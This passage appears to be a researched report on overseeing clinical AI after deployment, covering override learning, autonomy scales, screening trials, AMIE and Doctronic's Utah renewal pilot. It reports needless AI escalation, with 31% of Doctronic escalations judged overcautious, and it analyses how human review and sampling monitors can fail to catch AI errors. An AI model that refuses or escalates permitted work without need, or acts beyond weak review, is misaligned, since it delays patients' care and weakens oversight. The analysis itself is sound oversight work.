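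Without such a comparison, monitoring can mislead. In the ward example, the model predicts a risk of 30% but only 10% of the patients deteriorate, so the vendor's dashboard would suggest that the model had become inaccurate, and the natural response would be to retrain it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) argues that worse accuracy after deployment can be a sign of success, and that good accuracy can hide harm. For example, if a model predicts that certain patients will die whatever anyone does, so staff give them less treatment, more of them will die and the model will look accurate. Hospitals therefore have to monitor patients' outcomes as well as the model's accuracy. Comparing outcomes before and after installation is not enough, because other treatments and policies change at the same time.

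### Pre-approved change plans in the United States

A manufacturer normally needs a new review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before changing a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This discourages frequent updates. Since late 2022, US law has allowed an alternative called a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

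The FDA asks for three parts in a predetermined change control plan. The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data and retrain, test and release the model, including the results an update must achieve. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company will control the risks.

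A plan for the deterioration model might let the company retrain it each year on records from new hospitals, and release a new version under the plan only if it detects at least 80% of deteriorations on a fixed set of test cases. The plan also has to keep the device within its intended use, so the company could not use the plan to turn a warning for nurses into software that orders treatment.

The spoiled model in the ward example would look accurate if tested on the first year's records, because it predicts a 10% risk for patients of whom 10% deteriorated. A protocol that tested updates only on recent outcomes could therefore approve a version that drops a life-saving alert. Testing on records from before the model was introduced, or from a held-out group, would catch the problem.

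Under the plan, the manufacturer makes the decision, within limits that the FDA has accepted. Clinicians' overrides affect the update only if the manufacturer chooses to include them in its data. Such plans also apply only to software that the FDA regulates as a device, which excludes many of the simple alerts that hospitals write themselves.

A hospital can keep some control over when it adopts an update. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that hospitals check each new version against criteria set beforehand before approving it, and that they be able to return to the old one. It also warns that a system can remain accurate overall while getting worse at one hospital or with one type of equipment, which a vendor's national test might miss.

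### Learning from overrides

Chatbot developers often train their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two answers and the model is adjusted towards the ones they prefer. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating clinicians' overrides in the same way. If the software recommends one treatment and the clinician chooses another, the pair becomes a recorded preference. Edits are especially useful, because changing a dose from 20 mg to 10 mg shows that the drug was right but the dose was too high.

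Singh and colleagues' main example is SGLT2 inhibitors, a type of heart failure drug. Guidelines recommend them, but many primary care clinicians have never started a patient on one and refer the patient to a cardiologist instead. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians override the recommendation for this reason. A system that counted every response equally would rate referral as better and stop recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. It removes correct advice that is difficult to carry out, which may be where clinicians most need help.

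Their remedy is to give more weight to clinicians with greater skill in the relevant area:

weight = a + b × capability.

Capability runs from 0 to 1, and the developer chooses the positive numbers a and b. The next table simplifies the method by treating the weights as votes. It uses an assumed capability of 0.2 for each of the 35 clinicians who override and 0.8 for each of the 15 who accept.

| Weighting | Votes against the drug | Votes for the drug |
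|---|---|---|
| Everyone equal | 35 | 15 |
| a = 0.1, b = 1 | 10.5 | 13.5 |
| a = 1, b = 0.5 | 38.5 | 21 |

Giving more capable clinicians more weight prevents a bad recommendation only if the weight rises steeply enough with capability. But if it rises steeply, a few highly rated clinicians can outvote everyone else even when they are wrong.

The software also has to estimate how capable each clinician is. It starts with credentials and experience, then gives higher scores to clinicians whose choices its current model of good treatment predicts well. This is circular, since agreeing with the system makes a clinician's opinion count for more. A family doctor who often overrides renewals because of facts missing from the record could look incompetent.

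Singh and colleagues try to prevent this by sorting overrides into five types: a clinician's private knowledge about the patient, real disagreement about treatment, a lack of time or staff, a conflicting local protocol, and a lack of skill. Only real disagreement would fully count against the recommendation, while private knowledge would show that the record needs more information. But clinicians don't label their overrides this way, so the software has to infer the type from patterns such as how often colleagues accept the same advice.

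Developers would also test the trained model against patients' outcomes and reject it if the treatments it favours are associated with worse ones. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this test needs careful causal analysis, because a patient who was hospitalised after a referral might have been hospitalised anyway.

They also name several failures that their design doesn't prevent. If the most capable clinicians share a bad habit, the weighting amplifies it. Clinicians who accept nearly everything look like supporters of the system until it receives enough outcomes to show otherwise. It never receives many of these outcomes, because patients change insurers or get care elsewhere. The system could also learn to treat minority patients differently if experienced clinicians do so without medical reason, and the design has no safeguard against this yet.

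The hardest failure to notice would occur after the software stops making a recommendation. Suppose clinicians in one organisation have learned to refer too few patients to cardiologists. Their overrides lead the software to suggest referral less often, so clinicians have fewer chances to accept it. Patients who needed a cardiologist get worse, but nothing connects this to the missing suggestion. The override rate falls, which looks like progress. Singh and colleagues recommend occasionally showing suggestions that the system has nearly abandoned and tracking what it no longer recommends.

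Asking clinicians to review many recommendations may also reduce the quality of the training data. A clinician with 200 chronically ill patients would respond to an estimated 400 to 600 recommendations a week, or around 100 every working day. This would produce a lot of data, but clinicians would probably accept many of the recommendations after barely looking at them.

Under the proposed schedule, the software would update its estimates of clinicians weekly and its recommendations monthly, and re-estimate everything each quarter. The proposal comes from Altitude, a company with one working deployment, and its predictions are still being tested. There is no evidence yet that the proposal improves care, but its warning about suppressed advice applies to any system that learns from overrides.

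### When a report leads to restriction or withdrawal

A report of harm can stop a system without any retraining. Hospitals also find many faults through reports. Aaron and colleagues describe an earlier collection of 68 malfunctioning alerts, in which faults were most often found when users reported them through channels such as the help desk or a safety report. Only five were found through override comments.

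If the fault affects other hospitals, the company or a regulator has to act. In Australia, companies that supply medical AI must report adverse events and carry out recalls, which includes notifying users immediately, according to Hospital + Healthcare's *How are AI models approved for use in health care?* The regulator can also investigate a device at any time.

All of this depends on someone connecting the harm to the software. If the lisinopril patient arrives at an emergency department with dangerously high potassium, the staff will see a drug interaction. They may not know that an AI system recommended the renewal, and the practice that uses the system may never hear about the case.

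Hospitals can rely less on such reports by deciding in advance when to stop using an AI system. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*, a British study, examined two AI deployments and found that plans for monitoring and stopping were among the less complete parts of their preparation. It also found that staff often had no clear way to raise disagreements with the AI.

As a simple stopping rule, a practice could check 50 random renewals each week and suspend the software if three or more were unsafe. If 1% of renewals were unsafe, the practice would suspend the software about one week in 70. If the rate rose to 10%, it would suspend the software within the first week about nine times in ten.

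### Clinician oversight after deployment

Published studies seldom describe a lasting way for clinicians to correct a system. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all of the projects involved clinicians in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after it went live.

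This evidence does not fully support the title of Yesil's article. A study can leave out an arrangement that exists, particularly if it focused on the model's accuracy or ended soon after launch. Twelve studies are also too few to represent hospitals in general. A separate review, *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, describes an Australian trial, RAPIDx AI, that did build feedback from doctors and nurses into its deployment.

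The finding still fits a pattern others have noticed. Dr Luckraj, former chief medical officer of the Australian health service Healthdirect, told Pulse+IT that "organisations invest in upfront validation and then move on". Healthdirect's AI triage system used a feedback loop based on clinicians' overrides, which Luckraj called one of its most valuable forms of governance.

The best-documented feedback programmes, such as those in Boston and at Vanderbilt, covered rules that the hospital's own staff could read and edit. With a vendor's model, staff can usually only report a problem and wait, or switch the system off. Hospitals also lack agreed standards for when to do either. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, concludes that researchers still need to establish which measurements should trigger action after a system goes live.

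## Degrees of delegated authority

When clinicians approve less in advance, patient safety depends more on what people can notice and correct later. Systems that act without prior approval are often called autonomous, but the word covers very different arrangements. An insulin pump changes the dose every few minutes within limits that a clinician has set. An eye-screening device decides whether a photograph shows disease but does not treat the patient. A chatbot may choose which questions to ask a patient while a physician makes every treatment decision. A hospital therefore has to ask which task the software performs, what it can do without permission, and who has to agree before the result reaches the patient in order to know what a clinician can still correct.

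### A scale with five levels

Liu and Liu (2026) propose five levels of clinical autonomy in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*. The hypothetical examples in the table concern a patient with diabetes whose blood sugar is too high in the mornings.

| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Presents facts | Charts the patient's glucose readings |
| Advice | Recommends a decision | Suggests raising the evening insulin by two units |
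| Human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action that takes effect once a clinician approves it for that patient | Writes the new insulin order for the doctor to sign |
| Bounded delegated action | Acts within set limits, without approval of each case | Changes the dose by up to two units a week and escalates anything larger |
| Adaptive management | Manages care over time and adapts its own approach | Runs the insulin treatment for months, changing targets as the patient's health changes |

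One of the two boundaries Liu and Liu stress separates advice from human-confirmed execution, in which the software prepares actions that are ready to carry out. A doctor who receives advice still has to write the order, and may notice while choosing the dose that the patient has lost weight. If the software has already written the order, the doctor can approve a wrong dose just by signing. Liu and Liu therefore require the clinician's authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case.

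The other boundary separates human-confirmed execution from bounded delegated action, in which the software acts without anyone approving the individual case. The doctor may have approved the limits months ago but has not considered whether today's change suits this patient.

These definitions help classify some borderline arrangements. Suppose the software lists dose changes for fifty patients and the doctor approves them all with one click. This is still delegated action, because nobody has considered the patients individually. The same is true if the software sends each order after two hours unless a doctor stops it, because no doctor has explicitly authorised the order.

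The scale classifies a task and an action within a particular workflow, so a product has no fixed level. For example, the same insulin software could give advice in one clinic and change doses in another. The level also does not measure how reliable the software is. Liu and Liu call for independent tests of the scale, including tests of whether different assessors would assign the same level to the same arrangement.

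Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft legislation that Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted on the day the scale appeared. The draft has only three classes. An assistive system takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's "affirmative decision". A directive system can act before the provider reviews the action if it follows an approved protocol. Integrated autonomous systems make diagnoses or treatment decisions "without meaningful review". The assistive class seems to cover both a suggested dose and a finished order awaiting a signature, so the draft has no equivalent of Liu and Liu's boundary between advice and human-confirmed execution.

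### An older scale with ten levels

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles, and Sheridan published a widely used revision with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in 2000. At level 1 a person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. From level 7 to level 9 the computer acts first and tells the person afterward. It always does so at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only when its own rules call for it at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

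The older scale makes finer distinctions among systems that act alone, for which Liu and Liu's scale has only two levels. These distinctions matter for retrospective review because a clinician can't review a decision that the software never reported. But the older scale doesn't capture whether the person who approves an action has looked at the case, and approval without looking is a common weakness of review in medicine.

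The 2000 revision also rated four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The idea that one system can operate at several levels therefore dates back to at least 2000. Festor, Habli and Jia (2021) had already applied levels to medicine in *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems*, which linked them to safety assurance for clinical software.

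### Breast screening with two readers, one or none

In Sweden, Denmark and Spain, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed only one reader. The software, Transpara, scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

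On the five-level scale, the software's marks were advice, because a radiologist decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. The choice between one reader and two was closer to a bounded delegated action, because the software's score determined it. A radiologist still looked at every image and could spot a cancer that the software had scored low. But if that radiologist missed it, most women no longer had a second reader who might see it. The experiments with false suggestions and missing prompts on mammograms suggest that the software's errors make such misses more likely.

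The trial nevertheless found 29% more cancers than standard screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. A harder test is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Readers missed some of these cancers, and others grew after the screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

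The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, with an uncertainty range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers aimed to show that the AI group's rate was no more than 20% higher, and they narrowly succeeded. The result is good evidence that dropping the second reader for most women did not cause many more missed cancers, but it doesn't establish that AI prevents interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the comparison group, while specificity was 98.5% in both.

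The benefit of the extra detections is less clear. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not otherwise have been found within two years. An expert panel takes a favourable view in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, because most of the additional tumours were small but invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Finding such tumours early may well help, though some might never have caused harm.

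Two other programmes used Transpara but delegated different decisions. *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Vejborg, 2026) describes its use in Denmark's Capital Region, and *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* (OncoDaily) reports on a trial in Córdoba, Spain.

| Programme | Who reads lower-risk images | Who reads higher-risk images | Reading workload | Cancers found per 1,000 screenings |
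|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | One radiologist | Two radiologists | 44% lower | 6.4, compared with 5.0 |
| Capital Region, Denmark | One radiologist | Two radiologists | 33.5% lower | 8.2, compared with 7.0 |
| Córdoba, Spain | Nobody | Two radiologists | 63.6% lower | 7.3, compared with 6.3 |

The comparisons differ in strength. MASAI assigned women to the two methods at random, and the Córdoba trial applied both methods to the same images. The Danish figures compare the periods before and after the software was introduced, and other things may also have changed between those periods.

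In Denmark, the radiologist who still read the low-risk images found 14 cancers among 53,438 of them. All 14 were new or had changed since the woman's previous mammogram, which only the radiologist could see. As in the lisinopril case, the software made these errors because it lacked information that the human had. A programme might prevent many of them by giving the software the earlier images.

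Keeping that radiologist required about 3,800 readings for each of the 14 cancers found, or roughly 64 to 190 hours of work at one to three minutes per reading. The radiologists also recalled 201 low-risk women who turned out not to have cancer.

The Córdoba trial tested what happens without that reader. The software cleared every mammogram that scored 1 to 7, or 19,917 of 31,301. Two radiologists working without AI also read every image, so no woman depended on the software's clearance. They found 11 cancers among the cleared images. In a programme that relied on the software, those cancers could not have been found until the women noticed symptoms or came back two years later. The software may have missed more, because the trial couldn't count cancers that both radiologists also missed.

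The AI method still found more cancers overall, 228 compared with 198. The whole gain came from the images that radiologists read with AI support, because clearing an image can't detect a cancer. A programme that kept one reader for the low-risk images could have had the same gain and probably found some of the 11 as well.

That might not be worth the work. Radiologists with AI support found about one cancer per 100 readings of the riskier images, while unaided radiologists found about one per 3,600 readings of the cleared images, close to the Danish figure. A programme short of radiologists could reasonably use the time for reading cleared images elsewhere.

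The AI method also raised the share of women recalled from 4.8% to 5.5%, more than the trial's limit allowed. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that Elías-Cabot and colleagues, who ran the trial, called for more research on the legal and safety implications of leaving images unread.

The case for delegation depends heavily on which images the software handles alone. Vejborg describes two simulations based on 114,421 past Danish screenings. In one, AI read every image alone, with its threshold set to match the radiologists' sensitivity, and false alarms rose from 2,107 to 5,825. In the other, AI cleared the lowest-risk images and recalled the very highest-risk women, while two radiologists read the rest. False alarms fell by 25% and sensitivity barely changed, from 70.8% to 69.7%. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming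 in healthcare* (2025) argues for this kind of division, in which AI acts alone on a defined group of cases and supports clinicians on the others.

The software's place in the workflow also affects accuracy. RSNA describes a simulation with more than 249,000 mammograms from southern Denmark. Replacing the first reader with AI maintained the cancer detection rate, but replacing the second reader slightly lowered sensitivity. The workload fell by almost half either way.

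### Eye screening without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can lead to blindness. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, the first device to give a screening result for the condition without a clinician interpreting the images. A staff member at a family doctor's clinic photographs both eyes. The software then recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months.

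Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested the device at ten primary care sites in the United States. Among 819 patients with usable results, it detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy (a sensitivity of about 87%) and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (a specificity of about 90%).

The clinic delegates the reading of the photographs to the device but still decides whom to screen and how to treat them. The device is not meant for patients who already have symptoms such as persistent blurred vision, so staff have to identify those patients and send them directly to a specialist.

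People can correct the device's false alarms much more easily than its misses. The 65 patients it wrongly flagged would see a specialist, who would find little or no disease. The 25 it wrongly cleared would go home, and nobody at the clinic would normally have the training to see the mistake in the photograph. Their next chance of a diagnosis would be the following year's screening, unless their sight got worse first. Waiting is less dangerous than with most cancers, because retinopathy usually develops slowly, but some of the 25 could still lose sight that earlier treatment would have saved.

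The device also tests for only one disease, retinopathy. A specialist examining the same photograph might notice signs of glaucoma, which the software would not report. A trial that compares the software's results only with the correct retinopathy diagnosis doesn't count the missed glaucoma as an error.

Assessors could disagree about the device's level of delegated authority. A negative result is in practice a bounded delegated action, because the patient goes home without anyone else reading the image. A positive result is closer to advice, because the family doctor who receives it may still have to write a referral.

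### AMIE with a physician's approval

Google's research system AMIE talks to patients by text. *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025) describes how a version called g-AMIE divides the work. One component asks the patient questions. Another checks each of its replies and rewrites any that contain individual medical advice. A third writes a note for the physician, with a proposed diagnosis, a plan and a draft message to the patient. The physician later reads and edits the note, then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. Physicians overseeing g-AMIE worsened its diagnoses more often than they improved them.

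The system therefore operates at two levels. Choosing its questions without approval is a bounded delegated action, but its diagnosis and plan reach the patient only through human-confirmed execution. The limits seem to have held in a test with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. Independent physicians rated none of the conversations as definitely containing individual advice, although only one physician rated each conversation.

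The overseeing physician can catch a diagnosis that doesn't fit the recorded symptoms or a drug that doesn't suit the patient. A question that g-AMIE never asked is much harder to catch. If a patient gets chest pain on the stairs and g-AMIE doesn't ask about exercise, the note will contain no errors. The physician has to notice that the question is missing and request a consultation.

A few notes contained invented details, about as often as clinicians in the comparison groups misremembered something. The physician could check these details against the transcript, but that takes time, and a physician with dozens of notes waiting might not do it. The system's notes were also wordier than the clinicians' and took longer to review, and physicians described the work as mentally demanding.

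### A physician watching every conversation

The first study of AMIE with real patients used much closer supervision. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, had 100 patients at a Boston primary care clinic chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each chat live over a video call. This supervisor had to stop the chat if any of four things happened:

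- someone appeared to be in immediate danger of harm
- the conversation with the AI seriously distressed the patient
- the supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm
- the patient asked to stop

AMIE had more authority here than g-AMIE in one respect, because it told patients about possible diagnoses without anyone's approval. It presented these tentatively, as points to discuss at the appointment. The clinic kept every decision about tests and treatment. AMIE also wrote a management plan for each patient, but the researchers stored the plans without showing them to patients or clinicians.

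The supervisors never had to stop a chat, but on three occasions they spoke to the patient during or after one. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still in the future. A live supervisor is best placed to catch these errors because the physician can correct them before the patient acts on them.

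A live supervisor is less able to catch errors that depend on facts outside the conversation. In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026), AMIE could not see the patient's medical record or examine the patient. The clinician at the appointment could do both, and received AMIE's transcript and summary beforehand. But in 16 of the 60 completed surveys, clinicians reported that they hadn't had a chance to review either. In those cases the appointment was still a check on the diagnosis, but the clinician had not checked what AMIE had told the patient.

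The absence of stops is encouraging but limited evidence of safety. If 3% of such chats needed stopping, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100. The researchers also switched AMIE to a faster model after 50 chats. For either model alone, even if about 6% of chats needed stopping, there would be the same chance of seeing none in 50.

The patients were also at fairly low risk. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded patients who were pregnant or had mental health complaints. Two people whose chats revealed one of these reasons for exclusion are not among the 100. The study therefore shows little about the conversations in which a supervisor would be most likely to step in.

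Assigning one physician to each conversation is a sensible precaution in a first study, but it saves physicians no time. The study also had no comparison group. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced a randomised trial comparing AI with standard practice in virtual care, to be run with the US healthcare provider Included Health.

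### When a signature is only a formality

The five-level scale relies heavily on a clinician's approval. A hurried clinician who signs without looking has arguably delegated the decision, even if the hospital's policy calls it human-confirmed. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, physicians often sent faulty drafts to patients unedited. If this is common, confirmed action may become delegated action whenever a clinic gets busy, and a hospital that relies on the official level will overestimate how well its patients are protected.

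The best reply is to assign levels by what clinicians are observed to do. This fits Liu and Liu's definition, since an approval that nobody has thought about isn't informed. Utah's draft also supports this approach. According to Nonalgorithmic, it defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. Read literally, that definition would class a system as autonomous if providers sign its outputs without reading them. But signing might also count as the "affirmative decision" that makes a system assistive, so the draft may need to clarify which test takes priority.

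Behaviour is hard to observe well. Time per case is a weak measure, because an expert may need only seconds to reject a bad dose, and override rates are as hard to interpret as they are for alerts. A hospital would learn more by planting errors. Suppose it adds 40 wrong dose changes for invented patients to its doctors' queue over a month, and blocks them before they reach the pharmacy. If the doctors catch four, the catch rate is 10%, with an uncertainty range of about 3% to 24%. The software is then acting almost alone when it makes this kind of mistake, even though a doctor has signed every order.

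The same doctor may check every order on a quiet Tuesday and hardly any on a Friday evening. A hospital can't reclassify its software each time, but it can attach conditions to the software's level, such as a maximum number of orders per doctor per hour. Liu and Liu suggest recording a system's permissions and operating conditions in an "automation scope of practice", much as hospitals define what a nurse practitioner may do. If the conditions aren't met, the hospital withholds the action, moves the system down a level or suspends it.

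Hospitals could also abuse the practice of assigning levels by behaviour. A hospital that finds its doctors signing orders unread might relabel the system as delegated, giving the software more authority because its supervisors were too busy. It should instead either give its doctors enough time to review the orders or produce evidence that the software is safe without their review.

### Choosing to stay at a lower level

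A system doesn't have to be given more autonomy as it improves. Liu and Liu treat greater autonomy as optional and think that advice or human-confirmed execution may remain the right level. MASAI achieved its results with a radiologist still reading every mammogram.

In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, Liu and Liu (2026) argue that a machine's permission to take part in physical care should depend not only on its accuracy but also on how well people can recover from its failures. Their criteria are whether staff can detect a failure, interrupt it, and reverse it or treat its effects, and whether the possible damage has a limit. For example, a machine that repositions patients in bed might work almost perfectly and still, in a rare failure, pull out a breathing tube before a nurse could reach the stop button. Liu and Liu would restrict, redesign or refuse to authorise a machine that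 fails their criteria. They have not yet tested the approach in practice.

The same criteria are useful for decisions that involve no machinery. A cancer missed on a mammogram is hard to detect because nobody looks at the image again, and two years' growth may be impossible to reverse. An unnecessary referral from an eye-screening device is easy to detect and leads to one extra appointment. A clinic could therefore let the same software refer patients on its own while a human checks the patients it clears.

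In *From digital servitude to AI residents*, Zhai (2026) favours limited delegation over ever greater autonomy. AI would prepare low-risk, standardised work for a clinician to review, and the workflow would deliberately slow the clinician down at the riskiest steps. This would focus attention where errors matter most, but it still relies on clinicians reading the routine work.

A lower level of delegated authority isn't always safer, however. A reviewer who overturns many correct recommendations can do more harm than good, and review may make patients wait longer for a decision. If a screening programme has too few radiologists to read every image promptly, having them read low-risk women's scans could delay diagnosis for women whose scans show cancer.

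## Staged handover and the evidence each stage provides

Staged handover means reducing prior human review of an AI's decisions in steps, each of which depends on evidence from the one before. A practice whose doctors can't check every renewal promptly has a reason to drop some prior review, but dropping it all at once would expose every patient to errors nobody has looked for yet. Instead, the practice might have a doctor approve the first few hundred renewals, then let the software send them while a doctor reads each one the next day, and eventually have a doctor read only a sample. A gate is the rule for deciding whether the software may move to the next step.

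### How hospitals hand tasks to trainees

Hospitals already extend authority to trainee doctors in stages. A trainee first watches a procedure, then performs it with a senior doctor in the room, then with one available by phone, and finally alone. In 2005 the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed that supervisors entrust trainees with one "professional activity" at a time. A trainee may therefore renew prescriptions unsupervised long before inserting a chest drain alone.

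Some people would license AI on the same model. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's medical board, lists a state-monitored "digital residency" as part of one possible route to a physician's licence. The physician Eric Bressman has argued for common standards for when an AI tool is ready to practise, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

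The comparison with clinical trainees supports narrow tasks and gradual steps, but it fails in some important ways. For example, while a trainee's safety changes little from one day to the next, a vendor can update an AI model overnight, and evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one.

An AI also repeats the same error across all its patients. If one of a hospital's 50 trainees wrongly believes that patients taking both lisinopril and spironolactone need no potassium test, the mistake affects only that trainee's patients, and a colleague may notice it. Software with the same gap omits the test for every patient who takes both drugs.

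Supervisors also rely on trainees to ask for help when something seems odd, but software escalates only what its rules and data allow it to detect. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) quotes researchers who wrote about Utah's first pilot in *JAMA Internal Medicine*: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

Software also has some advantages over a trainee. A developer can test each release on the same 5,000 cases, far more than a trainee could repeat every month, and can restore the old version if the new one does worse. The evidence for trusting an AI could therefore be much better than that for trusting a trainee, if somebody collects it.

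### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the software runs on patients' live data but the treating staff don't see its outputs. A practice could run its renewal software this way for three months while doctors decide every renewal as usual, then compare the software's decisions with the doctors'.

The doctors never see the AI's answer, so it can't anchor their judgment or change patients' treatment. This keeps the AI's advice from contaminating the outcome data used for retraining. The software also has to work with the practice's real records, in which laboratory results can arrive late and outside prescriptions can be missing. A supplier's test set may not contain these problems.

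In a silent trial, if the doctor approves a renewal that the software would have refused, the practice can find out whether the patient came to harm. But it cannot find out what a drug would have done if the doctor stopped it and the software would have renewed it. The trial also gives no evidence about how staff will respond to the advice once they see it.

The practice has to decide beforehand what to do if the software detects a danger that the doctor has missed. Staying quiet about a possible potassium emergency for the sake of an experiment would be hard to defend, so somebody outside the treating team needs to watch for such cases and be able to warn the doctor.

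A system that interviews patients can't be tested entirely in a silent trial. In the Boston study of Google's AMIE, the silent trial covered the management plans that the researchers hid, but not the system's conversations with patients.

Utah's first pilot has no silent stage. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025, includes the company's proposal, which cites a study co-written by Doctronic's founders. In that study of 500 urgent-care video visits, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its top diagnosis matched in 81%. The study covered new complaints, but renewing a drug that a patient has taken for six years raises different questions, such as whether the patient's kidney function has declined.

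### What each stage can show

| Stage | When a clinician checks | Evidence it adds | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The AI's decisions never take effect | How the AI compares with unaided clinicians on live data | How staff and patients respond to it |
| Prospective review | Before each decision takes effect | Whether reviewers accept its decisions in real use | What would happen if nobody stepped in |
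| Full retrospective review | After every decision has taken effect | What happens to patients when nobody corrects the AI first | Errors that the reviewers also miss |
| Sampling | After a share of decisions have taken effect | Whether performance lasts | Most individual errors |

Prospective review protects patients by letting doctors stop bad renewals before they cause harm, but it also means that no one sees what those errors would have caused. The consequences of the AI's errors first appear in full retrospective review, so that review needs to happen quickly.

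Sampling can be slow to reveal a new fault. If a doctor reads a random 5% of cases, an average of 20 patients will have received a faulty decision by the time the doctor reads one of their cases. If doctors recognise the fault in only 40% of the faulty decisions they read, an average of 50 patients will have received one by the time the fault is recognised.

### Doctronic's three phases

Doctronic's service has been live in Utah since January 2026. For $4, it renews prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written for any of about 190 drugs. It can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

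The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The software then checks Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed prescriptions, and asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, recent illness and any blood tests the drug requires. If everything fits its guidelines, it approves the renewal. Otherwise, it escalates the request to a physician. The patient or pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

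Both lisinopril and spironolactone are on the list. Checking dispensing records should reveal the cardiologist's prescription that was missing from the hypothetical practice's file, if a pharmacy has filled it. The potassium level would still be missing, because Surescripts doesn't hold laboratory results.

The signed agreement sets out three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
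2. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives a different sequence, going straight from prior review to a 10% sample without the 1,000 retrospective reviews. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also describes the second phase as a 10% sample. The state has changed one term since the signing. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now has to reach 250 filled prescriptions and get the office's approval before it can advance.

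The change was an improvement, because under the original rule 250 cases spread over 190 drugs would have averaged little more than one case per drug. Even 250 cases per group is a small sample if the groups match the classes in the agreement's drug list. The heart and blood-pressure class alone has more than 30 drugs, so each would average about eight cases, and a rarely used drug might not appear at all.

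The agreement requires Doctronic to take measurements such as the AI's approval rate and its concordance, the share of cases in which the reviewing physician agrees with the AI. The state must approve each advance to the next stage, but the agreement doesn't specify how high concordance must be or what other results would prevent an advance.

### The first results

In May the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The next table applies the reported percentages to 1,000 requests.

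| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | The first physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Escalate | Appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Overcautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two physicians accepted 97% of the recommended renewals. Physicians considered 31% of the escalations overcautious.

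The 97% figure is biased upward because the second physician read only the disputed cases, so the second review could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. If second physicians had also read the 91 undisputed renewals in every 100 and queried 5% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 86 in 100.

Second physicians also queried about a third of the disputed cases they read, while first physicians queried 9% of all recommended renewals. This suggests that many of the disputed cases were more doubtful than the typical renewal, and that the first physicians weren't just being too strict.

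If unnecessary escalations also count as disagreements, agreement between the AI and the first physician over the same five months falls to 848 of the 1,000 cases, or 85%. The same system would therefore pass or fail a 95% gate depending on how the state defined agreement.

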